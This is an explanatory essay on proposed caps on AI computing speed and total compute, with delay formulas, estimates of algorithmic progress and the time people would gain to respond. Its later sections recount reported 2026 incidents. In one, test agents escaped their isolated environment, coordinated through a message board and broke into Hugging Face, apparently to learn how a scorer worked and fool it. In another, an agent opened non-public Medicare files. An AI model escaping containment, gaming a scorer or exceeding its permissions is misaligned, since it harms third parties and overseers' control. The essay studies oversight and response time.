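# Using the time that caps on AI computing speed would buy

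## What a compute rate cap is and the two kinds of time it could buy

A compute rate cap is a legal or hardware limit on how fast an AI system may compute while it runs. Several writers on AI policy have proposed one, alongside a limit on the total computing that may go into a system. They expect that AI would then advance and act more slowly, giving people longer to notice danger, pass laws and work out how to make AI systems safe. The amount of time a cap would provide can be partly calculated, but it is harder to tell whether companies and governments would use that time.

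A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with up to trillions of adjustable numbers. In training, computers adjust those numbers until the network scores well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Inference means running the finished model to produce answers or actions. Both take enormous amounts of arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second. Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, follow the usual practice of using FLOP for the calculations that go into a training run and FLOP/s for what a cluster of chips can do each second. Supporters of caps hope to leave more time for alignment research, which is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend and checking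 that they do.

A cap is a standing limit, and work below it goes on as before. A pause halts some activity for a fixed period or until some condition holds. A slowdown means that AI advances less in a month than it otherwise would have, for whatever reason. Writers do not always use the terms this way. In the draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, the cap is a ban on developing AI systems above a threshold, with no reference to speed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) uses "FLOP cap" for the total number of operations one actor may use in a given period. That comes close to a rate cap, since an allowance of 10^27 FLOP a year averages about 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. But a developer with fast enough machines could use the whole allowance in a week.

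### Aguirre's two limits

Anthony Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, argued for hard limits on the computing that goes into a neural network and on the speed at which it runs. Aguirre is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, but the essay gives his own opinions. He did not set numbers until an expanded version, *Keep the Future Human*, in March 2025. There he proposed that countries hosting AI systems allow at most 10^27 FLOP of total compute behind any model output, and at most 10^20 FLOP/s in producing outputs. Both are starting values that regulators could adjust. The cap on total compute was larger than any training run he knew of when he wrote.

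His plan starts with a step he calls a pause, in which the US government asks companies to stop new training runs above 10^27 FLOP. Smaller runs could continue, so this is a cap from the first day. Registration and licensing would follow within about a year, then an international agreement and an agency to oversee it.

The exact definitions are in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*. They rest on what Aguirre calls the compute causal graph. For a given output, say a paragraph or a piece of code, the graph takes in every digital computation whose result could have changed that output. This covers generating the text, training the model, preparing the data, and any work by other AI models that fed into these. The count stops where a person has made a significant change to the input. The sum over the whole graph is the Output Compute. The inference compute rate is how fast that sum grows from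 one output to the next. If one output has an Output Compute of C1, and the next, t seconds later, has C2, then

rate = (C2 − C1) / t

Training appears in both sums, so it cancels and leaves only the computing done for the new output. The original GPT-4, for example, needed about 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP per token (a word or part of a word). Aguirre takes seven tokens a second as roughly the pace of human thought, and at that pace GPT-4's rate is about 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

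For a model that runs steadily, the appendix gives a shortcut, which is to use the speed of the whole cluster. The shortcut and the definition give different answers for a chatbot that serves a million people at once. Those conversations do not feed into one another, so each has its own low rate under the definition, whereas the shortcut would count them all together. A regulator would have to choose between the two. Under the shortcut, the cap would limit how large an AI business can grow on one site as well as how fast any one system can run.

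Aguirre would enforce the rate through a "speed limit" in the hardware. A "governor", by default the company that sells the chips, would set the maximum inference speed. For example, each chip could store a list of the other chips with which it may exchange data, so that no one could wire together a cluster beyond a known size. A high-speed cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would also need regular permission from the governor to keep computing, and the governor could switch it off by withholding permission. The 2024 essay instead describes a minimum waiting time between successive computations once the total computation behind them passes a threshold.

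Even with the list of permitted connections, two clusters that are each within the limit could pass results to each other over an ordinary network, and only the accounting rules would then reveal them as one system. A chip's rated speed also doesn't determine how much useful work it does. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* describes an Nvidia design, reported in September 2025, that splits inference between two groups of chips and makes much fuller use of them with no change in peak FLOP/s.

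### How fast 10^20 FLOP/s is

According to a footnote in Aguirre's essay, 1,000 H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips that were common at the time) run inference at very roughly 10^18 FLOP/s. His cap is a hundred times higher, or about 100,000 H100s. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the power draw of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts, so a cluster at the cap would draw about 100 megawatts. The paper also puts the worldwide total of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. One cluster at the cap would hold around half a percent of them, or less if it used newer and faster chips.

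Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four name a compute threshold, and only two of these include a strict limit in FLOP/s, above which the activity would be illegal. Aguirre's proposal sets this limit at 10^20 FLOP/s, and *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, sets it at 10^19. Both also set a strict limit of 10^27 FLOP on total compute.

How a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s compares with human speed depends on the task. For producing plain text, the GPT-4 figure above implies that the cap allows some 25,000 times the human pace, either as one very fast stream or, more realistically, as thousands of copies working side by side. For hard reasoning, the multiple can be far lower. OpenAI's o3, which works through long chains of intermediate steps before answering, probably spent 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in a test called ARC-AGI, by Aguirre's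 estimate. A competent person solves such a puzzle in 10 to 100 seconds, so o3 would have needed about 10^20 FLOP/s to match that speed. This may be why the figure rose so far between the two versions of the essay, since footnotes in the 2024 text use a cutoff of 10^16. No single number can hold AI to human speed on every task. A cap of 10^20 would hold o3 to about human speed on this one kind of puzzle, but more efficient models would get more done within the same limit.

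### Stretching a job without shrinking it

The time a job takes is its total compute divided by the rate. A job of 10^27 FLOP therefore takes 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, at 10^20 FLOP/s, and about 3.2 years at Miotti's 10^19 FLOP/s. A rate cap alone sets the earliest date a job can finish but doesn't limit the job's size.

Only a limit on total compute can rule a job out altogether, which is presumably why both proposals include one. Under Aguirre's definitions, the two caps together would also force some human involvement every few months, though he does not spell this out. If an AI system ran continuously at the maximum rate, with each output building on the last, its Output Compute would reach 10^27 FLOP after 116 days, or sooner if training had used part of the allowance. The system would then have to stop unless a person had made a significant change to its input along the way.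 This assumes that the total cap applies to outputs, as it does in the main text of the essay. The table of risk tiers in the appendix applies it only to training, which would let the system run indefinitely.

### Calendar delay and intervention time

A cap buys two kinds of time, which help different people. Both are wall-clock time, meaning time as people experience it, not the amount of computing done.

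Calendar delay is how much later an AI capability arrives because of the cap. Suppose a company's AI systems are doing the research for a stronger model, and the research takes 10^27 FLOP of inference. On a cluster running at 10^21 FLOP/s, the systems would finish in about 12 days. Under a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, they would take about 116. The stronger model would arrive 104 days later, and legislators, safety researchers and rival companies would all have that extra time.

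Intervention time is the time between the start of an AI action and the point when people can no longer stop or reverse it. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps by itself, begins to copy itself out of the company's network, and the whole operation takes 10^23 FLOP, about what o3 used on ten to a hundred puzzles. At 10^21 FLOP/s, the agent finishes in under two minutes. The cap extends this to 17 minutes. That might be enough time for a security team to cut the connection, if an alarm went off and someone was on duty, but not enough to pass a law or run a research project.

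| Speed in FLOP/s | Very roughly, in H100 chips | Research job of 10^27 FLOP | Agent's action of 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 1,000,000 | 12 days | under 2 minutes |
| 10^20 (Aguirre's cap) | 100,000 | 116 days | 17 minutes |
| 10^19 (Miotti's cap) | 10,000 | 3.2 years | 2.8 hours |
| 10^18 | 1,000 | 32 years | 28 hours |

The sizes of the two jobs are invented, but the gap between them is probably typical, because building a new capability takes vastly more computing than a single harmful act. If so, one cap is unlikely to suit both purposes. A limit low enough to give people a full day to react to the agent would delay the research job by three decades, so AI companies would fight it. Some actions would take little longer under any cap. Deleting the only backup of a database takes one command, and a cap slows only the reasoning that comes before it.

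A cap can also give one kind of time without the other. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a strict limit of 10^24 FLOP on training and no strict limit on speed. This rule aims at calendar delay. Stronger models would come later or not at all, but existing models could still act as quickly as their hardware allows. Another rule could limit the speed of finished models but not their training. If human researchers still did most of the work on the next model, it would arrive on nearly the same date as without the rule, but it would act more slowly once in use, giving people more time to step in. As AI systems take over more of the research, the speed limit would also start to cause calendar delay. If a system already runs below the cap, the cap gives people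 no extra time of either kind.

Aguirre argues for a speed limit mainly as a way to keep humans in control while a system is running. He asks the reader to imagine a chief executive whose employees all work at a hundred times the executive's speed, and doubts that such a person could keep up. The 2024 essay likewise argues that people cannot stay meaningfully involved in an AI system that operates dramatically faster than they do. By that standard, a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s looks high, because for ordinary text it allows far more than a hundredfold speed advantage. A cap at that level seems better suited to delaying very large projects than to keeping people in charge of daily ones.

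### What the time is for

Aguirre writes that his plan would give humanity "valuable time and crucial control over the process", but he does not say how much time. Some of it is for government, because he worries that AI will move faster than large-scale regulation. He notes that the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force. More of the time is for science, because in his view nobody knows, even in theory, how to make an advanced system reliably value what people care about. He wants any later decision to build more powerful AI to rest on deep scientific understanding and a worldwide discussion, not on the outcome of a race between companies.

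The time the caps buy has no fixed end. The international agency could raise the limits if developers gave strong enough safety guarantees, for instance at the level of mathematical proof, or lower them to offset better algorithms. Aguirre expects both caps to become harder to maintain over the next decade as hardware gets cheaper.

As of October 2026, no jurisdiction appears to have adopted a compute rate cap. Koopmanschap and Barten, writing in July, treat both versions as proposals. Governments have used FLOP thresholds for milder purposes. The 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to register models above 10^26 FLOP but did not forbid them, and the EU's AI Act also contains FLOP-based thresholds. Because no cap is in force, estimates of what one would achieve have to come from models of AI progress, the time people have taken to respond to other dangers, and earlier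 pauses in AI and other fields.

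## How many months a cap buys and how long it keeps working

AI systems improve because developers use more computing to train them, and because researchers find better algorithms and data that get more out of each operation. A cap stops the growth in computing but leaves researchers free to improve the algorithms. How long it delays progress therefore depends on how much of that progress comes from each source.

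### A formula for the delay

Researchers often combine the two in a quantity called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose training compute grows by a factor of e^c each year and efficiency by a factor of e^a. Effective compute then grows by e^(c+a) a year, and a capability T years away needs e^(T(c+a)) times today's effective compute. If a cap freezes training compute now, only better algorithms can close that gap, and

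new wait = T × (c + a) / a

If a capability would arrive in T years without the cap, the cap delays it by T × c / a years, where c and a are the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors for compute and algorithms. If compute would otherwise grow 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, c is about 1.50 and a is about 1.10. A capability five years away would then take 11.8 years, a delay of 6.8 years.

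| Compute growth per year | Algorithmic improvement per year | Added to a five-year wait | Added to a one-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 3-fold | 6.8 years | 16 months |
| 5-fold | 6-fold | 4.5 years | 11 months |
| 5-fold | 10-fold | 3.5 years | 8 months |
| 5-fold | 60-fold | 2.0 years | 5 months |

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models what happens once AI does AI research, and assumes that compute and software each account for half of recent progress. Under that assumption, c equals a, and a freeze doubles any wait.

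The delay is proportional to how long the danger would take to arrive without a cap, so a cap adds little time if the danger is already close. A higher cap also adds less time. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a cap at ten times the largest current training run would have no effect for 17 months. If algorithms also improve sixfold a year, that cap would add 3.2 years to a five-year wait, compared with 4.5 years for a cap set at the size of the largest current run. The formula best fits a limit on total training compute, because a cap on computing speed alone does not limit the size of a training run.

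### How fast compute and algorithms improve

Compute growth is the better-known number. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts it at about fivefold a year for the largest training runs. The 4.5 in the table is the midpoint of an earlier estimate of four- to fivefold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also cites that estimate.

This growth may slow even without a cap. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimate that each tenfold increase in a company's computing adds about a year to the time between planning and use, because the company has to wait for new data centres, then power plants, then chip factories. A trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030 on the current trend, but they expect it around 2035. Training runs could still keep growing at the same pace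 for a year or two if companies gave them a larger share of the machines. After that, a cap would prevent less growth. If compute only doubled each year without a cap, and algorithms improved sixfold a year, the cap would add 1.9 years to a five-year wait.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary far more. They usually measure how fast the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study, by Ho and others, of language models released between 2012 and 2023. The figure covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Using updated data, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a 95% interval of 1.5- to 64-fold.

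In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models on one scale of capability, using scores from 38 tests. They used three families of Llama models, each built to a single recipe in several sizes, to measure how much capability rises with compute alone, and credited the rest of the rise among leading models to better algorithms. Their central estimate is a sixfold improvement in algorithms, but the data from the three families together are consistent with anything from no improvement to 50-fold.

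The same study allows a rough check on the formula. Leading models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, and Ho and colleagues estimate that they would have gained about 0.3 with training compute held fixed. At those rates, five years of progress would take 9.2 years with fixed compute, close to the formula's 9.5. The match is only weak support for the formula, because both results use the same estimate of algorithmic progress. The study's range for the fixed-compute gain is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, which would put the delay anywhere between six months and 22 years.

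The 60-fold figure is from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. For each of a series of test scores, the post tracks the smallest amount of training compute that anyone had used to reach it, for models from 2023 to 2025. That amount fell at a median rate of 16-fold a year and a weighted average rate of about 60-fold. The post's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

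Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected in a comment on the full post that the method is unreliable, since its results for individual scores ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold. He also suspected that newer models are better tuned to the tests. But he agreed that threefold is too low for the rate the post measures, at which developers catch up with a level someone else has already reached. Those developers can train on the stronger model's outputs, and they know that the goal is possible. The delay from a cap depends on progress at the frontier, where there is no stronger model to copy. The 60-fold rate is therefore probably too high to use in the delay formula, which means that the resulting estimate of two years is probably too short.

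*The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for algorithmic progress, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Across that interval, if compute would otherwise have grown fivefold a year, a cap would delay a capability that was five years away by between about 2 and 12 years. The evidence doesn't seem good enough to narrow that range much further.

### When algorithmic progress itself needs compute

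The formula holds only if algorithms keep improving at the old rate after the freeze. They might not, because some inventions help more in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. At the scale of 2023 training runs, this one switch accounts for 72% of the efficiency gains in the study, measured on a logarithmic scale. For a model trained with only 10^16 FLOP, a decade of progress may have raised efficiency no more than 20-fold.

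Much of the progress that seems to come from a stream of new ideas may therefore come from a few old ideas that became more useful as compute grew. A freeze would end that source of progress. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also distinguishes advances that depend on compute from those that do not, and estimates the transformer's gain at 10- to 50-fold at large scale. Epoch AI estimates that the results in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* imply an improvement of about 2.2-fold a year at 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, a freeze would add ten years to a five-year wait. However, that paper's experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so the 2.2-fold figure is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude.

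Researchers also need compute to try out new ideas, and Whitfill and colleagues built a forecast around this. Their measure of capability is the time horizon, devised by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes with a given success rate. At a 50% success rate, it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The model has two equations:

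Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is the compute researchers use for experiments. The second equation comes from the economics of innovation. More experiments speed up progress, and a larger β means new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiments take constant shares of a company's research compute. Since horizons and compute both grew at steady rates over the period, they conclude that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the time horizon.

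In this model, a cap on all research compute, including experiments, would make efficiency gains shrink each year, so the delay would be much longer than in the simple formula, where algorithms keep improving at rate a forever. A cap on the size of each training run would do less, because companies could keep adding smaller experiments.

Whitfill and colleagues tested their model on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the AI models use the same algorithms but differ in size. If the researchers are right, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after correcting for how efficiently each AI model had used its compute. The lines flattened somewhat at the highest compute, and the researchers do not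 regard evidence from two families as decisive.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's own projection of its spending up to 2030, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend in compute continued. At 80% reliability, it would reach that horizon seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow years. When they added human researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. When they allowed for diminishing returns to compute, a one-week horizon came seven years late instead of two.

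The absolute dates already look too late. Ho and colleagues extrapolate their capability scale to a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028. *METR time horizons now 10x year* points out that horizons grew faster in 2024 and 2025 even though compute growth did not speed up, which suggests that capabilities depend less on compute than Whitfill and colleagues thought. Some of the gain came from new training methods that used only a fraction of the total compute, and a cap would probably not have prevented that part. With faster progress, AI could also pass a one-month horizon before the projected slowdown begins. The four-year gap is best taken as an illustration of what a cap would do, not a forecast, because it comes from a slowdown in spending and the model leaves out the possibility that AI researchers could make up for a shortage of compute.

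### Slowing the AI systems that do research

A cap on inference delays progress by slowing the research that AI does. Suppose a project's steps must be done in sequence, and AI's steps take up half the total time before the cap. If the cap makes AI's steps take ten times as long, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 times as long. The factor is 1.9 if AI's steps take up a tenth of the time, and 9.1 if they take up nine tenths.

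These factors are upper limits, since a company could hand a step back to people if the cap made AI slower than they are. It could also choose which work to slow down. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* describes a hypothetical company that replaces each researcher with 30 AI systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed. If a cap cut the company's total FLOP/s tenfold, it could switch off 27 of every 30 systems and run the other three at full speed. Steps that have to happen in order would go as fast as before, and the company would lose only work that it could have done in parallel. To slow those sequential steps, a rule would have to limit the speed of each system, as Aguirre's idea of a minimum wait between computations would.

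An inference cap could still greatly affect the delay formula. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that work on algorithms is ordinary research and engineering, which AI might take over relatively early. If it did, *a* could rise well above its historical value, and a limit on training compute alone would buy much less time.

### How a fixed cap weakens

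Better algorithms also weaken a cap's protection over time. Suppose regulators limit training compute to a tenth of what a dangerous system would need with today's methods. That margin lasts ln 10 / a years, where a is the natural log of the yearly improvement factor. This is 2.1 years if algorithms improve threefold a year, 1.3 years at sixfold and under seven months at 60-fold. The fast catch-up rates can apply if a large existing model already has the dangerous ability, because small developers can learn from it. The margin may then disappear within months. It should last longer if no model has the ability yet.

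Regulators could lower the cap every year to compensate, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a training job that needs 16 H100 chips today would need only one in two and a half years. Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the gain in computing per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year. Together, these trends cut the cost of reaching a given capability almost fourfold a year. MIRI's researchers expect that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

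For this reason, MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, restricts research as well as compute. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s could operate only in monitored facilities. Member states would prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence, and monitored training runs could use only approved methods. To check compliance, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. MIRI thinks this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

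MIRI worries about sudden jumps in efficiency as well as steady improvement. According to a 2024 study by Ho and others, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. Another jump of that size could come with little warning. Researchers might also find an approach to AI that needs far less compute than current methods, in which case a FLOP limit would fail altogether.

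By the delay formula, restricting research as well as compute could make the delay much longer. If compute grows fivefold a year, algorithms improve sixfold a year, and a capability is five years away, a freeze on compute alone would delay it by 4.5 years. Restrictions that halve a, the rate of algorithmic progress, would delay it by 1.8 years without any limit on compute. Both together would delay it by 14 years, because under a freeze all further progress has to come from algorithms, which the restrictions slow.

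The drawbacks are serious, and the authors acknowledge most of them. People would go without useful AI capabilities, AI companies and financial markets would lose money, the United States would give up its technological lead, and inspections could leak secrets. Governments would have to keep track of researchers, and an authoritarian government could abuse that power. The authors describe restricting research as controversial and normally a bad idea, and they want exceptions for specific applications such as self-driving cars. They accept these drawbacks because they think superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. Someone who thinks the danger is much lower would find it hard to justify banning a field of research, and would have to settle for a cap alone and the shorter delays described above.

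### How long a cap takes to set up

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* roughly assumes that the treaty would take effect one to two years after the paper was written. If algorithms improve threefold a year until then, a run of 10^24 FLOP will achieve what took 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the paper was written. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which MIRI calls near-frontier, were trained with about that much compute. This is one reason MIRI sets the limit so far below the largest training runs. A low limit also adds some time. If it is a hundredth of the largest existing runs, developers need 2.6 years to match those runs if the compute required falls sixfold a year, or 1.7 years if it falls 16-fold a year.

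The equipment for checking compliance also takes time to prepare. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers how inspectors could verify that a data centre is only running finished models, not training new ones. The author thinks that with a year's preparation, governments could securely remove the fast cables between racks of chips or limit how much data passes between the racks. They could probably also recompute a sample of the outputs to confirm where they came from, and check that the declared work accounts for nearly all of the computing or memory in use. Regularly wiping the chips' memory may be impractical.

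The simpler measures might hardly slow training. The author guesses that the stronger ones would hold for at least a year, unless AI was already speeding up research on algorithms. Governments could use that year to develop more robust controls built into the chips. No one had shown the stronger checks working at the required accuracy, although the author later became more confident that engineers could build some of them at short notice. These are one person's estimates after about a week of study.

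Each year spent preparing a cap also shortens the delay it can provide. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, a freeze that begins in two years adds 2.7 years to a five-year wait, compared with 4.5 for a freeze starting now. A freeze that takes a year to set up would not delay a capability that is only a year away.

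## Time for warning signs to appear and be acted on

How early governments start preparing a cap depends partly on when they see a reason for one. A warning sign is an event that gives people evidence of a serious danger from AI before AI has done great or lasting harm. Writers on AI safety call a public event of this kind a warning shot. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it as a public display of misalignment that does not threaten humanity's existence. Misalignment here means an AI system pursues something its developers did not intend. An alarm that only a company's staff see can also be a warning sign, and it may come weeks before the public learns anything.

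### Which delays follow the calendar

For a warning sign to lead to a response, an event must occur, someone must detect it, someone must disclose it to the people who need to know, investigators must work out what it means, and people with authority must act.

Some of these stages take people a fixed number of days, however fast AI runs. If AI runs at a tenth of its normal speed, it does a tenth as much work in those days, and people gain. Other stages last until AI has done a fixed amount of work. Slowing AI tenfold makes these stages ten times as long, but AI still does the same amount of work before they end.

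Warning signs such as rare kinds of misbehaviour appear at a rate that depends on how many hours of work AI agents do, not on how many weeks pass. Detection can depend on the calendar, as when an auditor reads the logs every Friday, or on agents' activity, as when an automatic alarm goes off only after agents have left enough traces. Disclosing a problem, understanding it and acting on it depend mostly on the calendar, because lawyers, investigators and officials do most of the work.

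### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. The agents got out and, while looking for ways to get a passing score on the test, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Most of the dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

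| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days before or after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | 46 before |
| 27 June | An alarm leads OpenAI staff to the message board, and they let the test continue | 14 before |
| 5 July | Another alarm reveals that agents have taken control of a shared software service | 6 before |
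| 11 July | Agents obtain the first Hugging Face data and, 11 hours later, run their first command there | 0 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents | 2 after |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible | 9 after |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 10 after |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | 46 after |

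According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed and failed to act on several early signs. Its alarms worked at least in part. On 27 June, on-call staff traced an alarm to the right test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, they took the software service offline and began fixing its weaknesses, but the leaders of incident response did not understand what the message board meant. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by 12:06 a.m. the agents were on the internet again.

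Slower AI probably would not have helped on 27 June, when staff looked at the evidence and let the test continue. It might have helped after the restart. At a tenth of the speed, the roughly four days between the restart and the breach would have been about forty, which might have given someone time to work out what the message board was for.

The breach began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face noticed it within days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI tools that sort the company's security data and connected several signals. But according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, the alarm was not labeled "critical", so nobody paged the on-call team immediately, and Hugging Face acknowledged that it lost valuable time as a result. The company has since changed its system so that a serious alarm reaches someone within minutes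 on any day.

OpenAI found out because its agents attacked again, this time inside its own network. An alarm went off on 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later. The next day they found stolen passwords and keys, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Reuters reported in July that OpenAI noticed the attack only after Hugging Face had contained it, in a story that Republic World ran as *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*. OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" in the story, but its own report confirms that order of events.

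Understanding the attack took longest. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. A month later, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported instead that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. METR also found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

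METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and did not examine the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although METR stated that any other removals important to the conclusions are noted in the report. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called these terms extremely restrictive and suggested that the law should require independent investigations of serious incidents. METR expects a full investigation of root causes to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

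Hugging Face and METR both used AI to investigate. Hugging Face used it to reconstruct more than 17,000 actions in hours instead of days, and METR had AI agents do much of its reading, though it describes them as often unreliable. A cap that slowed these tools as much as it slowed the attackers would also lengthen the investigation. However, Hugging Face ran its analysis on its own machines, which probably used far too little computing for a cap like Aguirre's to affect them.

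### The Medicare files

Disclosure took much longer in another case from the same summer. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this on 10 September, 84 days later, and a parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October. These dates don't show how long OpenAI took to notice, or how long it then knew before the government did.

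Slower AI progress could only have limited what happened during the delay, because it would not have made OpenAI's managers or lawyers act faster. If a cap had halved the pace of progress, AI would have advanced as much in those 84 days as it otherwise would in 42. A duty to report such an incident within a few days of finding it could have saved much more time, provided OpenAI found it early. Both cases eventually became public. Incidents with longer delays may still be unknown, so these two could make companies look faster than they usually are.

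### The July attack at a tenth of the speed

The dates of the Hugging Face intrusion allow a rough test of what a cap would have done. About 58 hours passed between the first exposure of Hugging Face's data and the last recorded action. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face had cut the agents' network access before that action, so containing the attack took at most about 58 hours.

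Suppose agents work for d hours at full speed before they leave enough traces to set off an alarm, and people then need h hours to respond. If a cap makes the agents s times slower, then

hours until containment = s × d + h

work done by then, in full-speed hours = d + h / s

The cap reduces only the work that agents do while people are responding. How the 58 hours divide between d and h is uncertain, and the results vary greatly with the split. In the table, agents slow down tenfold as soon as they obtain the first data.

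| What the 58 hours depended on | Time until containment | Work done, in full-speed hours | How far the agents get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the calendar | 2.4 days | 6 | They have some passwords and keys but have not run a command |
| Half traces, half calendar | 13 days | 32 | They control several groups of servers but have not copied the source code |
| Only traces | 24 days | 58 | As far as in July |

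If Hugging Face was going to check its systems on Monday anyway, a cap would have stopped most of the attack. If it first needed to see a fixed number of suspicious actions, the cap would only have stretched the attack to more than three weeks.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. The agents' own actions, such as scanning the network or making unusual requests, set off every alarm in the case. But the breach ran through a weekend, and the on-call team heard about it late, so some of the 58 hours must have been human delay.

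A slower attack might also be harder to see. The alarm of 5 July came after the agents overloaded the software service and crashed it. At a tenth of the load, the service might have kept running and nobody would have investigated. Rob T. Lee, a former head of research at the security training institute SANS, notes that the agents' early probes at Hugging Face each fell below the threshold for a response. Spreading the same probes over more days would make them even harder to notice for a system that counts events per hour.

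On the other hand, people can follow slow events more easily. According to noze, Hugging Face recovered 7,677 actions from 11 July, or more than five a minute. At a tenth of the speed, there would have been one about every two minutes, slow enough for a person to follow as they happened. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the actions failed, so there would have been plenty of failed attempts to notice, provided someone was watching.

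Aguirre's and Miotti's caps probably wouldn't have slowed the agents. A model does about two operations per token for each adjustable number it uses. If 1,200 agents each ran a model that uses 280 billion such numbers and produced 100 tokens a second, together they would use about 6.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. That is less than a hundredth of Miotti's limit of 10^19 and less than a thousandth of Aguirre's, even if regulators counted all the agents as one system. Slowing them tenfold would take a cap of about 7 × 10^15 FLOP/s. OpenAI's models may need much more or less computing per token than this estimate assumes, but they would have to need about 150 times as much for Miotti's limit, the lower of the two, to affect them.

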